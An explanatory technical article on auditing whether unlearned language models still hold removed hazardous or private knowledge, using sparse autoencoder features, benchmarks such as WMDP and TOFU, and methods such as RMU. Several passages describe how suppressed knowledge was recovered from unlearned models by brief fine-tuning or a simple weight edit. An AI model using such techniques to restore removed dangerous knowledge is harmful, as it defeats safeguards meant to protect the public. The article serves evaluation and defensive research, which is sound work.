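# Checking for leftover knowledge after unlearning with sparse autoencoder features

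## What is a feature audit, and why are output tests not enough?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Developers want this mainly because European data protection law lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, which a language model may have memorised, and because a model trained on a lot of virology could help someone make a weapon. A feature audit is a way to check whether the knowledge is gone. The auditor runs the unlearned model on text about the removed topic and examines its activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process the text. If patterns that accompanied the topic before unlearning still appear, the model may have kept more knowledge than its answers show.

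An unlearning method usually works from two collections of data. The forget set holds the knowledge that should go, and the retain set holds knowledge that should stay. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define the goal by way of a model that developers can rarely afford to build, one trained on everything except the forget set. Write $p^*$ for the probabilities that this model would give to its outputs and $p_u$ for those of the unlearned model. Unlearning should then find

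$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two distributions and $\mathcal{P}$ contains the distributions that the method can reach. A model trained without the forget set is a reference model, and it shows what true ignorance looks like. The definition concerns outputs only, so in principle a model could satisfy it perfectly and still encode the whole forget set.

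### Two benchmarks

To build the *TOFU* benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned language models on all of the pairs, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the models learn these facts only through fine-tuning, a reference model is easy to make by fine-tuning the same base model on only the remaining authors. For each question, the researchers computed a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer. They then tested statistically whether the unlearned model's ratios differed from the reference model's. None of the four unlearning methods they tried passed this test when the task was to forget 2 authors, and on the larger forget sets the models that scored well had become unusable.

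The other standard benchmark covers knowledge that models pick up in pretraining. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so they are safer to publish than the dangerous knowledge itself. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions. Making a reference model would require a second pretraining run without the relevant literature, so researchers usually compare the unlearned model's accuracy with the 25% expected from guessing.

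### What a near-chance score leaves open

Li and colleagues tested their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, RMU lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by only one point. Guessing on WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions would give about 318 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 15, but the model got about 397 right after unlearning. It therefore still scored above chance, though general biology knowledge or clues in the wording could account for part of the difference.

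Suppose the score had fallen to exactly 25%. The model may have lost the knowledge, so that its activations on a question about viruses no longer contain any information about the right answer. This is removal, which some papers call deletion. Or its middle layers may still encode the answer while something later in the model keeps it out of the output. This is suppression. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Suppression or Deletion*. They count knowledge as deleted only if the forgotten representations are gone from every layer, and they point out that accuracy on the forget set cannot establish this.

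Multiple-choice scores are also ambiguous because a model can score at chance by favoring one letter. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always picks A scores 25% whatever it encodes. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, saw a similar pattern when they applied RMU to gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. It answered A on 25% of the questions before and 62% afterwards. For their own measurements, they counted only questions that the original model got right under all 24 orderings of the options. This left 172 of the 1,273 questions, compared with 560 that the model answered correctly in the usual format. The stricter count is better evidence that the original model had the knowledge, but it doesn't show whether an unlearned model has lost an answer or is withholding it.

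A model's output probabilities reveal somewhat more than its answers do. Maini and colleagues describe an "illusion of forgetting", in which a model that always produces the most likely next word starts to answer wrongly, yet gives the correct answer the same probability as it did before unlearning. But an unlearning method can lower that probability too, possibly without removing the knowledge.

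Some researchers have therefore tried to recover the knowledge. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) briefly trained unlearned models on loosely related material and found that public medical articles could be enough to bring back harmful output. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) restored about 71% of what Zephyr-7B had lost on WMDP-Bio by making a simple edit to the RMU model, with no further training. The edit did not restore the rest, so suppression and something deeper can coexist in one model. Li and colleagues had themselves written that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

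Recovering knowledge after unlearning is good evidence that it was suppressed rather than removed only if the recovery procedure doesn't supply that knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues) shows that some published tests introduce substantial new information into the model. If a model can answer biology questions again after training on medical articles, it may have retained the knowledge or learned it again from the articles. This is a reason to want a test that examines the model's internal state without adding knowledge to it.

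The difference between removing knowledge and suppressing it matters more for some purposes than for others. Ren and colleagues suggest that a legal duty to delete data may call for removal, while a filter on harmful knowledge may need only suppression. The difference also matters more when people can download and edit the model's weights, because they have more ways around suppression than people who see only the text a company's server returns.

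### How the main methods change a model

**Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization.** Ordinary training raises the probability of each next word in the data, and gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set. Its loss has no natural stopping point, so the model can slide into gibberish, and developers often add ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) replaces the loss with one that levels off:

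$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the probability the model being trained gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Once the answer is much less likely than it was originally, $r$ is close to zero and the loss is nearly flat, so its gradient is small.

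**RMU.** This method acts on activations and leaves the output to follow. Li and colleagues draw a random direction $u$ once and then train the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}} - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

where $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the activations at one chosen layer before and after the change, $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and $\alpha$ weighs the second term. On forget-set text the activations move towards $c\,u$, which later layers find hard to process, and on retain-set text they stay where they were. For biology the forget set consisted of research papers and the retain set of Wikipedia text, and the unlearned model also lost introductory virology that it should have kept. The target need not be random: Dang, Nguyen and colleagues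 (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, aimed the activations at a direction associated with truthfulness, and the unlearned models then scored higher on a test of truthful answers.

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) introduces ELM, which trains a model to be less likely to generate text that it would itself classify as being about the target topic. A further loss term keeps the output fluent. The resulting models score near chance on WMDP and write more fluently about the erased topics than RMU models do.

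A blunter approach is to discard the trained weights of some layers and train those layers again on the retain set. Jang and colleagues tested twelve unlearning methods on image classifiers, including a version of this approach called EU-K, and found that most of the methods only suppressed the knowledge they were meant to remove.

Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by whether they are designed to remove knowledge or suppress it. They list gradient ascent and negative preference optimization as removal methods and RMU as a suppression method. They also review growing evidence that gradient ascent mostly suppresses knowledge, even though it is designed to remove it. A method's design is therefore a poor guide to what knowledge remains, so an auditor has to examine the model itself.

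### From the residual stream to features

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, typically a few thousand numbers long. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it, and after the last layer the model converts the vector into a prediction of the next token. Because the residual stream holds the combined output of the earlier layers and is the only input to the later ones, it is an obvious place to look for leftover knowledge.

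A single entry of the vector seldom stands for anything recognisable. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the whole vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe its two halves as an encoder $f$, which turns an activation vector $h$ into a list of values $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list:

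$$z = f(h), \qquad \hat{h} = b + Dz$$

In a common design the encoder multiplies $h$ by a matrix, adds an offset and replaces negative results with zero. The vector $b$ is a constant, and each column of the matrix $D$ is one direction. All the columns together form the dictionary. One entry of the dictionary, with its activation value at each token, is a feature, or in some papers a latent. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

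$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - b - D f(h) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right]$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the use of many features, often through the sum of the values in $z$. Other designs keep only the $K$ largest values at each token. The reconstruction residual, $e = h - (b + Dz)$, is the part of $h$ that the decoder fails to reproduce.

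A toy case shows the parts together. Let the activation vector have four entries, $h = (3.4,\ 3.7,\ 0.8,\ 1.9)$, let $b$ be zero, and let the dictionary hold six directions. At this token the encoder gives a value of 5 to a direction $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0,\ 0)$ that responds to text about viruses, a value of 2 to a direction $(0,\ 0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$ that responds to laboratory methods, and zero to the other four. The decoder then produces

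$$5\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0,\ 0) + 2\,(0,\ 0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (3.0,\ 4.0,\ 1.2,\ 1.6)$$

and the residual is $(0.4,\ -0.3,\ -0.4,\ 0.3)$. Its squared length is 0.5, out of 29.5 for the whole vector, so the two features account for about 98% of it. With the sum of the values as the penalty, the loss at this token is $0.5 + 7\lambda$.

Real dictionaries are far larger. One that Farrell and colleagues used, for an early layer of gemma-2-2b-it, has about 16,000 features, of which about 59 are active at a typical token. In the smaller gemma-2b-it, they singled out feature 9163, at layer 9 of 18, which activates on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its highest activation was 10.88 on the WMDP-Bio questions and 2.6 on an equal amount of ordinary web text. The SAE's training loss contains no topics, so people, or language models working for them, propose the link between a feature and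 a subject afterwards and then have to test it.

A linear probe, by contrast, starts with the property of interest. The researcher collects activations from labeled examples, such as text about viruses and text about other subjects, and trains a linear classifier on them. With two labels, the classifier computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the weights $w$ and offset $b$ are learned in training. Its accuracy on examples held back from training measures how well a straight boundary in activation space separates the labels. Dang and colleagues use the weight vector of such a probe as the direction of a concept. Li and colleagues trained a four-way probe to pick the correct option on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half. On RMU models, the probe did only slightly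 better than chance at every layer, and they concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially. But Arditi and Chughtai recovered much of the lost score from an RMU model, so low probe accuracy does not prove that the knowledge has been removed.

### The audit and its two questions

To audit with SAE features, the auditor first looks in the original model for features tied to the topic, for example those that activate often on the forget set and seldom on the retain set. The auditor then runs the unlearned model on the same forget-set text, passes its activations through the SAE and checks whether those features still activate. If they do, the model still represents something about the topic, which suggests the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. If they don't, the knowledge may have been removed, but other changes can also stop the features from activating.

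The auditor has to determine whether the reading is accurate. If unlearning deletes the toy vector's virus component, leaving $(0.4,\ -0.3,\ 0.8,\ 1.9)$, the virus feature correctly reads zero. But the feature also reads zero if unlearning instead rotates that component by 90 degrees, giving $(4.4,\ -3.3,\ 0.8,\ 1.9)$, and none of the six directions in the dictionary responds to the change. In that case, a component as large as the old one still marks the text as being about viruses, but it is now in the residual, whose squared length has grown from 0.5 to 30.5.

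Even an accurate reading of a feature's activity may not show whether the model retains dangerous knowledge. Feature 9163 responds to mutation and selection, which any model must represent to understand ordinary biology, so its activity after unlearning would not show that the model can still answer a dangerous question. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against equating an inactive feature with absent information, because an SAE may spread one concept over several features or represent it with a more specialised one.

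## How is a feature audit carried out?

Before comparing the original and unlearned models, the auditor has to choose which layers to examine, an SAE for each layer, and the features tied to the topic. These choices then stay fixed. Most published rules for choosing features come from researchers who used SAEs to carry out unlearning rather than to check it. They wanted features that would spoil dangerous answers when altered, and these may differ from the features that best reveal leftover knowledge.

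### Choosing layers and a dictionary

The residual stream at a layer depends only on the weights up to that layer. If an unlearning method changes only layers 5 to 7, as RMU does in *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025), every feature at layer 3 has exactly the same activity as before on the same text. An auditor who looked only at layer 3 would find no change, however well the method had worked. The layers worth examining are the last one that the method edits and those after it.

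Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, criticise earlier work for picking a layer without enough evidence. They compared six layers of a 26-layer Gemma model by altering activations along cybersecurity features and measuring how far accuracy fell on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Accuracy fell most when they altered layer 3, and the effect shrank with depth. This result is useful to a developer who wants to disrupt the model, but a change at layer 3 passes through almost the whole network and can do damage that has little to do with the topic. For reading features, Ashuach and colleagues preferred late layers (14 in Gemma-2-2B, 24 in Llama-3.1-8B), where features tend to be easier to interpret. An auditor does best to cover several layers, because an unlearning method may suppress a topic's features near the end of the model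 but leave them intact in the middle.

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so most researchers take one from a public collection such as Gemma Scope, which covers Google's Gemma 2 models. SAEs differ in width, which is the number of features they hold, and in how many features are active on a typical token. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs and found that those that reconstruct activations better aren't reliably better at practical tasks. They advise developers to test new designs with between 20 and 200 active features per token.

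They also measured feature absorption, a defect that matters a good deal to an auditor. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE that activates both a "pig" and a "mammal" feature on the word "pig" incurs the sparsity penalty twice. It can reduce the penalty by learning "mammal except pig" instead of "mammal". Similarly, a feature for words starting with S may activate on 95% of such words but miss an arbitrary 5%. A general virus feature could likewise be inactive on text about one particular virus, even in the original model, because a narrower feature activates instead.

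Ordinary dictionaries may have no feature at all for a very narrow target, such as one person. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, explain this through the training loss. If an activation is a sum of uncorrelated concepts, the reconstruction error is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j)$$

where $E_j$ is the energy of concept $j$, meaning the average squared length of its contribution, and $C_j$ is the share of that energy that the SAE captures. In a Qwen model trained on TOFU's invented authors, they compared the three strongest directions in the background text with the three strongest that remained in the forget-set activations once they had taken the background directions out. The background directions had about 329 times the energy. At that ratio, an SAE gains more from capturing another 1% of the background than from capturing the whole of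 the target. The authors call this a stylised account of the incentive and don't claim that an ordinary SAE can never learn such a feature. Their own SAE has an extra training term that rewards features which stay active across paraphrases about one author and weak on other text.

### Choosing the topic features

Feature $j$ fires at token $t$ if its activation there, $z_j(t)$, is above zero. Its firing rate on a text is the share of tokens at which it fires. The selection rules combine firing rates and activation sizes in different ways, and three invented features show how much the choice of rule matters. Each count is out of 100,000 tokens, with virology papers as the forget text and Wikipedia as the retain text.

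| Invented feature | Tokens where it fires, forget text | Tokens where it fires, retain text | Activation when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| General biology | 30,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Viral capsids (protein shells) | 3,000 | 20 | 8 |
| One particular toxin | 100 | 0 | 12 |

**Firing rates.** Farrell and colleagues discard every feature whose firing rate on retain text is above a limit, for example 0.01, and keep the $N$ features that fire most often on forget text:

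$$S = \text{top-}N \text{ by } r_j(\text{forget}), \quad \text{among features with } r_j(\text{retain}) \le 0.01$$

Here $r_j$ is the firing rate. The general biology feature fires on 2% of retain tokens, so the rule excludes it, and the capsid feature ranks first. The rule doesn't account for how strongly a feature fires, so a feature that fires weakly but often ranks above one that fires strongly but rarely.

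The result also depends on the retain text. Farrell and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, and almost any biology looks distinctive next to those. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) used harmless biology papers and a limit of 0.0001, which even the capsid feature's 20 firings in 100,000 tokens would exceed. A strict limit leaves features that are more specific to the hazard, but it removes those for whatever dangerous virology shares with ordinary virology.

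Khoriaty and colleagues also report that exact zeros were rare in their dictionary, and they raised the firing threshold slightly above zero. The rarity of zeros is surprising because most features in a sparse dictionary should be at zero on most tokens. A feature's firing rate depends on the threshold, so the auditor should choose a threshold in advance and use it for every model.

**Count difference and activation ratio.** CRISP, the unlearning method of Ashuach and colleagues, computes two statistics for each feature:

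$$\Delta_j = n_j(\text{forget}) - n_j(\text{retain}), \qquad \rho_j = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{forget}} z_j(t)}{\sum_{t \in \text{retain}} z_j(t) + \epsilon}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens at which the feature fires and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The method takes the $k$ features with the largest $\Delta_j$, then discards those with $\rho_j$ below 3. The general biology feature now comes first, with a difference of 28,000 and a ratio of 15. The toxin feature's difference is only 100. Since the researchers tried values of $k$ from 5 to 50, a feature like it would probably never reach the second step, where its ratio would have been the best of all. Raw counts also favor whichever text is longer, so the two texts need to be about equal in length. In their own experiments the retain text was general biology, which would probably have ruled out the general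 biology feature.

**F1 score.** Jang and colleagues worked with image classifiers, where each image belongs to a known class. They first discard features that always or never fire, then score the others for each class by

$$F1_j = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision}_j \cdot \text{recall}_j}{\text{precision}_j + \text{recall}_j}$$

A feature's precision is the probability that an image patch belongs to the class if the feature fires on it, and its recall is the probability that the feature fires on a patch from the class. The audit keeps the best $5K/4$ features, where $K$ is the number of features the SAE allows to be active at once. This came to 20 features for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNette, which both have ten classes of photographs, with larger images in ImageNette.

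The rule gives the three invented features scores of 0.45 for general biology, 0.06 for capsids and 0.002 for toxins. All three have a precision above 0.9, so their order depends on recall. High recall makes sense for a class like birds, whose members look alike, but a body of knowledge such as virology consists of many separate facts. A feature for any one of those facts will fire on only a small part of the text.

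**Squared activations.** Dynamic SAE Guardrails, from Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, is a method that suppresses chosen features only when an input activates enough of them. Its selection statistics are

$$F_j = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[z_j^2\right], \qquad R_j = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[z_j^2\right], \qquad \text{ratio}_j = \frac{F_j}{\max(R_j, \epsilon)}$$

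The method keeps the features whose ratio is at or above a chosen percentile, usually the 95th, and ranks them by $F_j$. Squaring favors strong activations, so if all three invented features pass the cut, the capsid feature ranks first at 1.92, followed by general biology at 1.20 and the toxin at 0.14. The percentile is a weak filter because it keeps about 800 features from a dictionary of 16,000, regardless of how many relate to the topic. Wang and colleagues use the same statistics but divide by the number of documents instead of tokens, which raises the scores when documents are long.

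Muhamed and colleagues justify the squares with a small causal model. Suppose that setting feature $j$ to a value $a$ shifts the mean of the model's output by $a\,u_j$, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ around it. The KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) between the output with the feature at its usual value and the output with the feature at zero then averages

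$$\text{Influence}_j = \frac{\lVert u_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[z_j^2\right]$$

The factor $\lVert u_j \rVert^2$ measures how sensitive the output is to the feature. It cancels in the ratio of a feature's influence on forget text to its influence on retain text, so under this model that ratio has a causal meaning. It doesn't cancel between two different features, and the authors acknowledge that activation size need not rank features by influence. Their final ranking by $F_j$ can therefore put a very active feature that hardly affects the output above a less active one that the answers depend on. In practice the rule did somewhat better than firing rates, lowering WMDP-Bio accuracy by a further 8% on average at equal suppression strength.

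**Mean activation over background.** Zehavi and colleagues score each feature separately for each person whom the model should forget:

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j(\text{target})}{\mu_j(\text{background}) + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the mean over tokens of $z_j(t)$ multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder direction. This rule puts the toxin feature first, because its background activity is zero and only $\epsilon$ limits its score. It will do the same for a feature that fired on two forget-set tokens by accident, which is a real danger when the forget set is twenty questions about one author. Requiring a minimum number of firings would help. The length of the decoder direction cancels out of the score, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, but it matters when an auditor adds up activity over several features. A value of 5 on a direction of length 0.5 changes the activation vector no more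 than a value of 2.5 on a direction of length 1.

**Published labels.** Neuronpedia, a public website, has short descriptions of the features in many dictionaries. Muhamed and colleagues searched it for "Biology" and took the top 20 results, so they needed no forget set or retain set. Suppressing these features lowered WMDP-Bio scores more effectively than RMU did. The list would be less useful for an audit because its labels refer to things like "biological processes and laboratory techniques". Like the general biology feature in the example, these features should activate in any model that understands school biology. Some labels are also wrong.

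For an audit of dangerous knowledge, the best of these options is probably to require a minimum number of firings on the forget text and strictly limit firings on harmless text from the same field. This rule selects features like the toxin one, whose activity after unlearning would be harder to explain by ordinary knowledge. An auditor can also run a broader rule to check whether the result depends on which features were selected.

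### Freezing the choice and running the text

The auditor chooses features on the original model only. Choosing them again on the unlearned model would leave out the features that unlearning had silenced, so the unlearning method would look worse than it was. Jang and colleagues pair the features of the original and unlearned models using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching between two lists. This is necessary when each model has its own SAE, because two SAEs number their features differently. If both models share one SAE, feature 9163 is the same direction in both, and the auditor can compare them directly as long as the SAE still fits the unlearned model.

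An auditor should choose features on one part of the forget text and measure them on another. The features that score highest on a sample do so partly by chance, so they will usually be a little less active on fresh text even if the model hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues used the forget set for both steps. They chose the ten features with the highest squared activation on it and the ten with the lowest, then reported the large gap between the two groups on the same set as evidence that the first group carried information about the topic, but the selection alone guarantees such a gap.

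Both models should be run on the same fixed text. If each generated its own, an unlearned model that produced gibberish would show little topic activity simply because the gibberish wasn't about the topic. Fixed text also lets the auditor compare the models token by token. Karvonen and colleagues leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text or pad it to length, because some SAEs were not trained on them.

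An audit should use features that the unlearning method did not directly suppress. CRISP fine-tunes the model to lower the activations of the features it selects, so low activations in those features show only that the fine-tuning achieved this. An independent audit would need other features, preferably from another dictionary or layer.

### Measuring what remains

For each feature, model and text, the auditor records the firing rate and the mean activation over all tokens. Feature persistence is then the share of the original activity that remains on forget text:

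$$\text{persistence}_j = \frac{m_j^{\text{unlearned}}}{m_j^{\text{original}}}$$

where $m_j$ is the mean activation. The firing rate helps to explain a change in the mean. If the mean has fallen by a quarter, the feature may be a quarter weaker at every token, or it may be as strong as ever on most of the text and silent on the rest. The second pattern would lead the auditor to look at which passages had gone silent.

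Persistence alone exaggerates what is left, because a model that had never seen the forget set would also activate many of these features. Such a reference model still reads the word "virus" in the text and knows some ordinary biology. The auditor can subtract its activity from both of the other models:

$$\text{excess persistence}_j = \frac{m_j^{\text{unlearned}} - m_j^{\text{reference}}}{m_j^{\text{original}} - m_j^{\text{reference}}}$$

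This is 1 if unlearning has changed nothing and 0 if the unlearned model matches the reference. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how much the two measures can differ.

| Mean activation of one feature | Original | Unlearned | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget text | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Retain text | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Raw persistence is $4.5/6.0 = 75\%$, but this overstates the failure to unlearn, because 4.0 of the original 6.0 would be there without the forget set. The forget set accounts for the other 2.0, and 0.5 of that remains after unlearning, so excess persistence is $(4.5-4.0)/(6.0-4.0) = 25\%$.

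The second row of the table shows whether the change is specific to the topic. The feature is as active on retain text as before, so unlearning has affected it only on forget text. If its mean on retain text had fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, persistence would be 75% there too, most likely because unlearning had weakened the feature everywhere. Features unrelated to the topic provide another control. Ashuach and colleagues sort features into target, benign and shared groups. If the benign and shared features change as much as the target features, the method has disturbed the whole layer. The reference model can also be checked, since its value on retain text should be close to the original model's.

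Excess persistence is more sensitive to error than raw persistence. If the unlearned model's mean is uncertain by 0.2 either way, raw persistence lies between 72% and 78%, but excess persistence lies between 15% and 35%. When the original and the reference are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the result is meaningless, because the feature doesn't distinguish a model trained on the forget set from one that wasn't. Excess persistence can also be negative, if unlearning has pushed the feature below its level in the reference model. This is also a difference from the reference, and may be a sign that the unlearned model is suppressing the topic.

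A suitable reference model is often hard to get. For WMDP, pretraining one from scratch would be expensive, and the new model would arrange its activations differently, so the original's dictionary probably wouldn't fit it. A reference also lacks the target knowledge only if its training data does. Jang and colleagues' retrained classifiers had not seen the forget class in fine-tuning, but they started from a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a huge collection of labeled photographs, and many of their features came from that pretraining. Without a good reference, an auditor can report raw persistence and the retain-text control but cannot say how much of the remaining activity is leftover knowledge.

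Persistence measures the amount of activity, which is different from the amount of information. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure the latter. Let $Y$ record whether a text belongs to the forget set, and let $B$ and $U$ be the activations of the original and the unlearned model. They split what the original's activations reveal about $Y$ into two parts:

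$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{unique}}^{B} + I_{\text{shared}}$$

Unlearned knowledge is what the original model has and the unlearned model no longer does. Residual knowledge is what both models share, and it can be estimated by training one linear probe on each model and requiring the two probes to make the same predictions.

The two kinds of measure can give very different results. For example, unlearning might lower a feature's value on all forget text from 8 to 2, while its value on all retain text stays at 0. The feature's persistence is then 25%, but it still separates the two kinds of text perfectly, so all of the information remains. Residual knowledge, like persistence, needs a reference for comparison, because a model that had never seen a set of virology papers could easily tell them from other text by their vocabulary.

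### Watching features and intervening on them

In the steps so far, the auditor only runs the models and records their activations. This can show that a feature is still active, but not whether the model's answers depend on it. To test that, the auditor has to change the feature's value and see what happens to the output.

Farrell and colleagues ran a test of this kind on gemma-2b-it, using a WMDP question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Feature 9163, which represents natural selection and adaptation, was active mainly in the correct option, A. When they set the feature to zero wherever it fired, the model still gave A a probability above 0.99. Values down to −5 changed little. Between −10 and −15 the model began to favor C, and at about −20 it gave C a probability above 0.99. An audit that only observed activations would have counted the feature as clear evidence that the model knew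 the answer, even though the model could answer correctly without it. Other features may carry the same information, or the model may represent natural selection here without using it to choose an answer.

The strongly negative values are harder to interpret because the SAE never produces a negative activation, so a value of −20 takes the model well outside normal use. Farrell and colleagues tested whether the feature's own direction mattered by pushing along the directions of random features instead, at the same tokens. This made unlearning much less effective in gemma-2-2b-it, but in gemma-2b-it, the model in the bat example, the random features' directions worked just as well. Wrong answers after a large push may therefore show only that the push disrupted the model at those tokens.

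Setting features to zero is a gentler intervention than pushing them strongly, but Karvonen and colleagues consider it a more demanding test. A concept's influence disappears only if the auditor has found all of the features that represent it, whereas a strong push on a few of them can be enough to change the output. Jang and colleagues used this test to check the 20 features they had selected for the forget class of CIFAR-10. Setting those features to zero in the original classifier lowered accuracy on that class by 95 to 99 percentage points, depending on the layer, and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than a quarter of a point. This is good evidence that the classifier relied on those features as a group, and an auditor of a language model would want a similar result before drawing conclusions from the activity of the selected features.

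The way the auditor removes a feature also matters. Replacing the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, minus the feature, throws away the reconstruction residual as well. Zehavi and colleagues found that this step harmed performance on retain text even before they had removed any features. It is safer to subtract only the chosen features from the original vector:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{j \in S} z_j\, d_j$$

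where $S$ is the set of chosen features and $d_j$ is the decoder direction of feature $j$. Karvonen and colleagues get the same effect in most of their tests by adding the residual back after the change.

Removing the features from the original model tests whether its knowledge of the topic depended on them. Removing them from the unlearned model tests whether any remaining correct answers still depend on them. In their restoration test, Jang and colleagues put the features' original values back into the unlearned model, which shows whether its later layers can still turn those features into a correct answer. A successful restoration doesn't show that the unlearned model had kept the features, because the auditor supplied their values from the original model.

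## Can a dictionary made for the original model read the unlearned one?

Comparing a feature before and after unlearning makes sense only if the SAE still works on the unlearned model. Its developers fitted the encoder to the original model's activations, which unlearning then changes. In the common design, feature $j$ has the value

$$z_j = \max(0,\ w_j \cdot h + b_j)$$

where $w_j$ holds the encoder's weights for that feature and $b_j$ is its offset. If unlearning turns the activation vector $h$ into $h + \delta$, the sum inside the brackets changes by $w_j \cdot \delta$. A virus feature can fall to zero because unlearning has deleted the virus component, but also because it has added a large unrelated vector that happens to point away from $w_j$.

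Researchers check the fit of an SAE with two measures. Unexplained variance compares the reconstruction residual with the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Normalized reconstruction error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the mean. Added loss is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations and the later layers run as usual.

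### Dictionaries mostly survive ordinary fine-tuning

Most of the evidence comes from chat models, which developers make by fine-tuning a base model on conversations. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) had the nine-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 write 1,024 responses. They reconstructed its activations with SAEs trained on the base model and with SAEs trained on the chat model itself. The base model's SAEs added only slightly more loss than the chat model's own, but they left more variance unexplained. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight of existing features and adds some chat features that have little effect on the next token. An SAE that misses these new features would leave variance unexplained without adding much loss.

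Auditors have reason not to rely on added loss alone. Suppressed knowledge by definition has little effect on the output, so an SAE could miss all of it and still add almost no loss.

Farrell and colleagues made a similar check before using Gemma Scope's base-model SAEs on gemma-2-2b-it. Over 409,000 tokens of web text, the SAE's reconstruction increased the loss by 0.8631 in the base model and 0.8860 in the chat model. The SAE therefore transfers with little further damage, but it misses a good deal even in the base model it was made for. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, an increase of 0.86 multiplies perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between) by about 2.4.

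*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports good transfer for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, but not for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose chat weights are unusually far from its base weights. Even in the models where transfer worked, the SAEs failed on activation vectors of extreme length. These were less than 1% of the total, mostly at start-of-text markers and line breaks, and had to be left out of the main results. Some unlearning methods produce very long activation vectors on the text that an auditor wants to examine.

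A good reconstruction also doesn't mean that the same features are active. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the chat versions, where reconstruction was only 7 to 9% worse. They then ran each pair of models on identical text and picked out the tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which was between 13 and 17% of tokens. For these they computed an intersection ratio:

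$$\text{IR} = \frac{\lvert F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}} \rvert}{\lvert F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}} \rvert}$$

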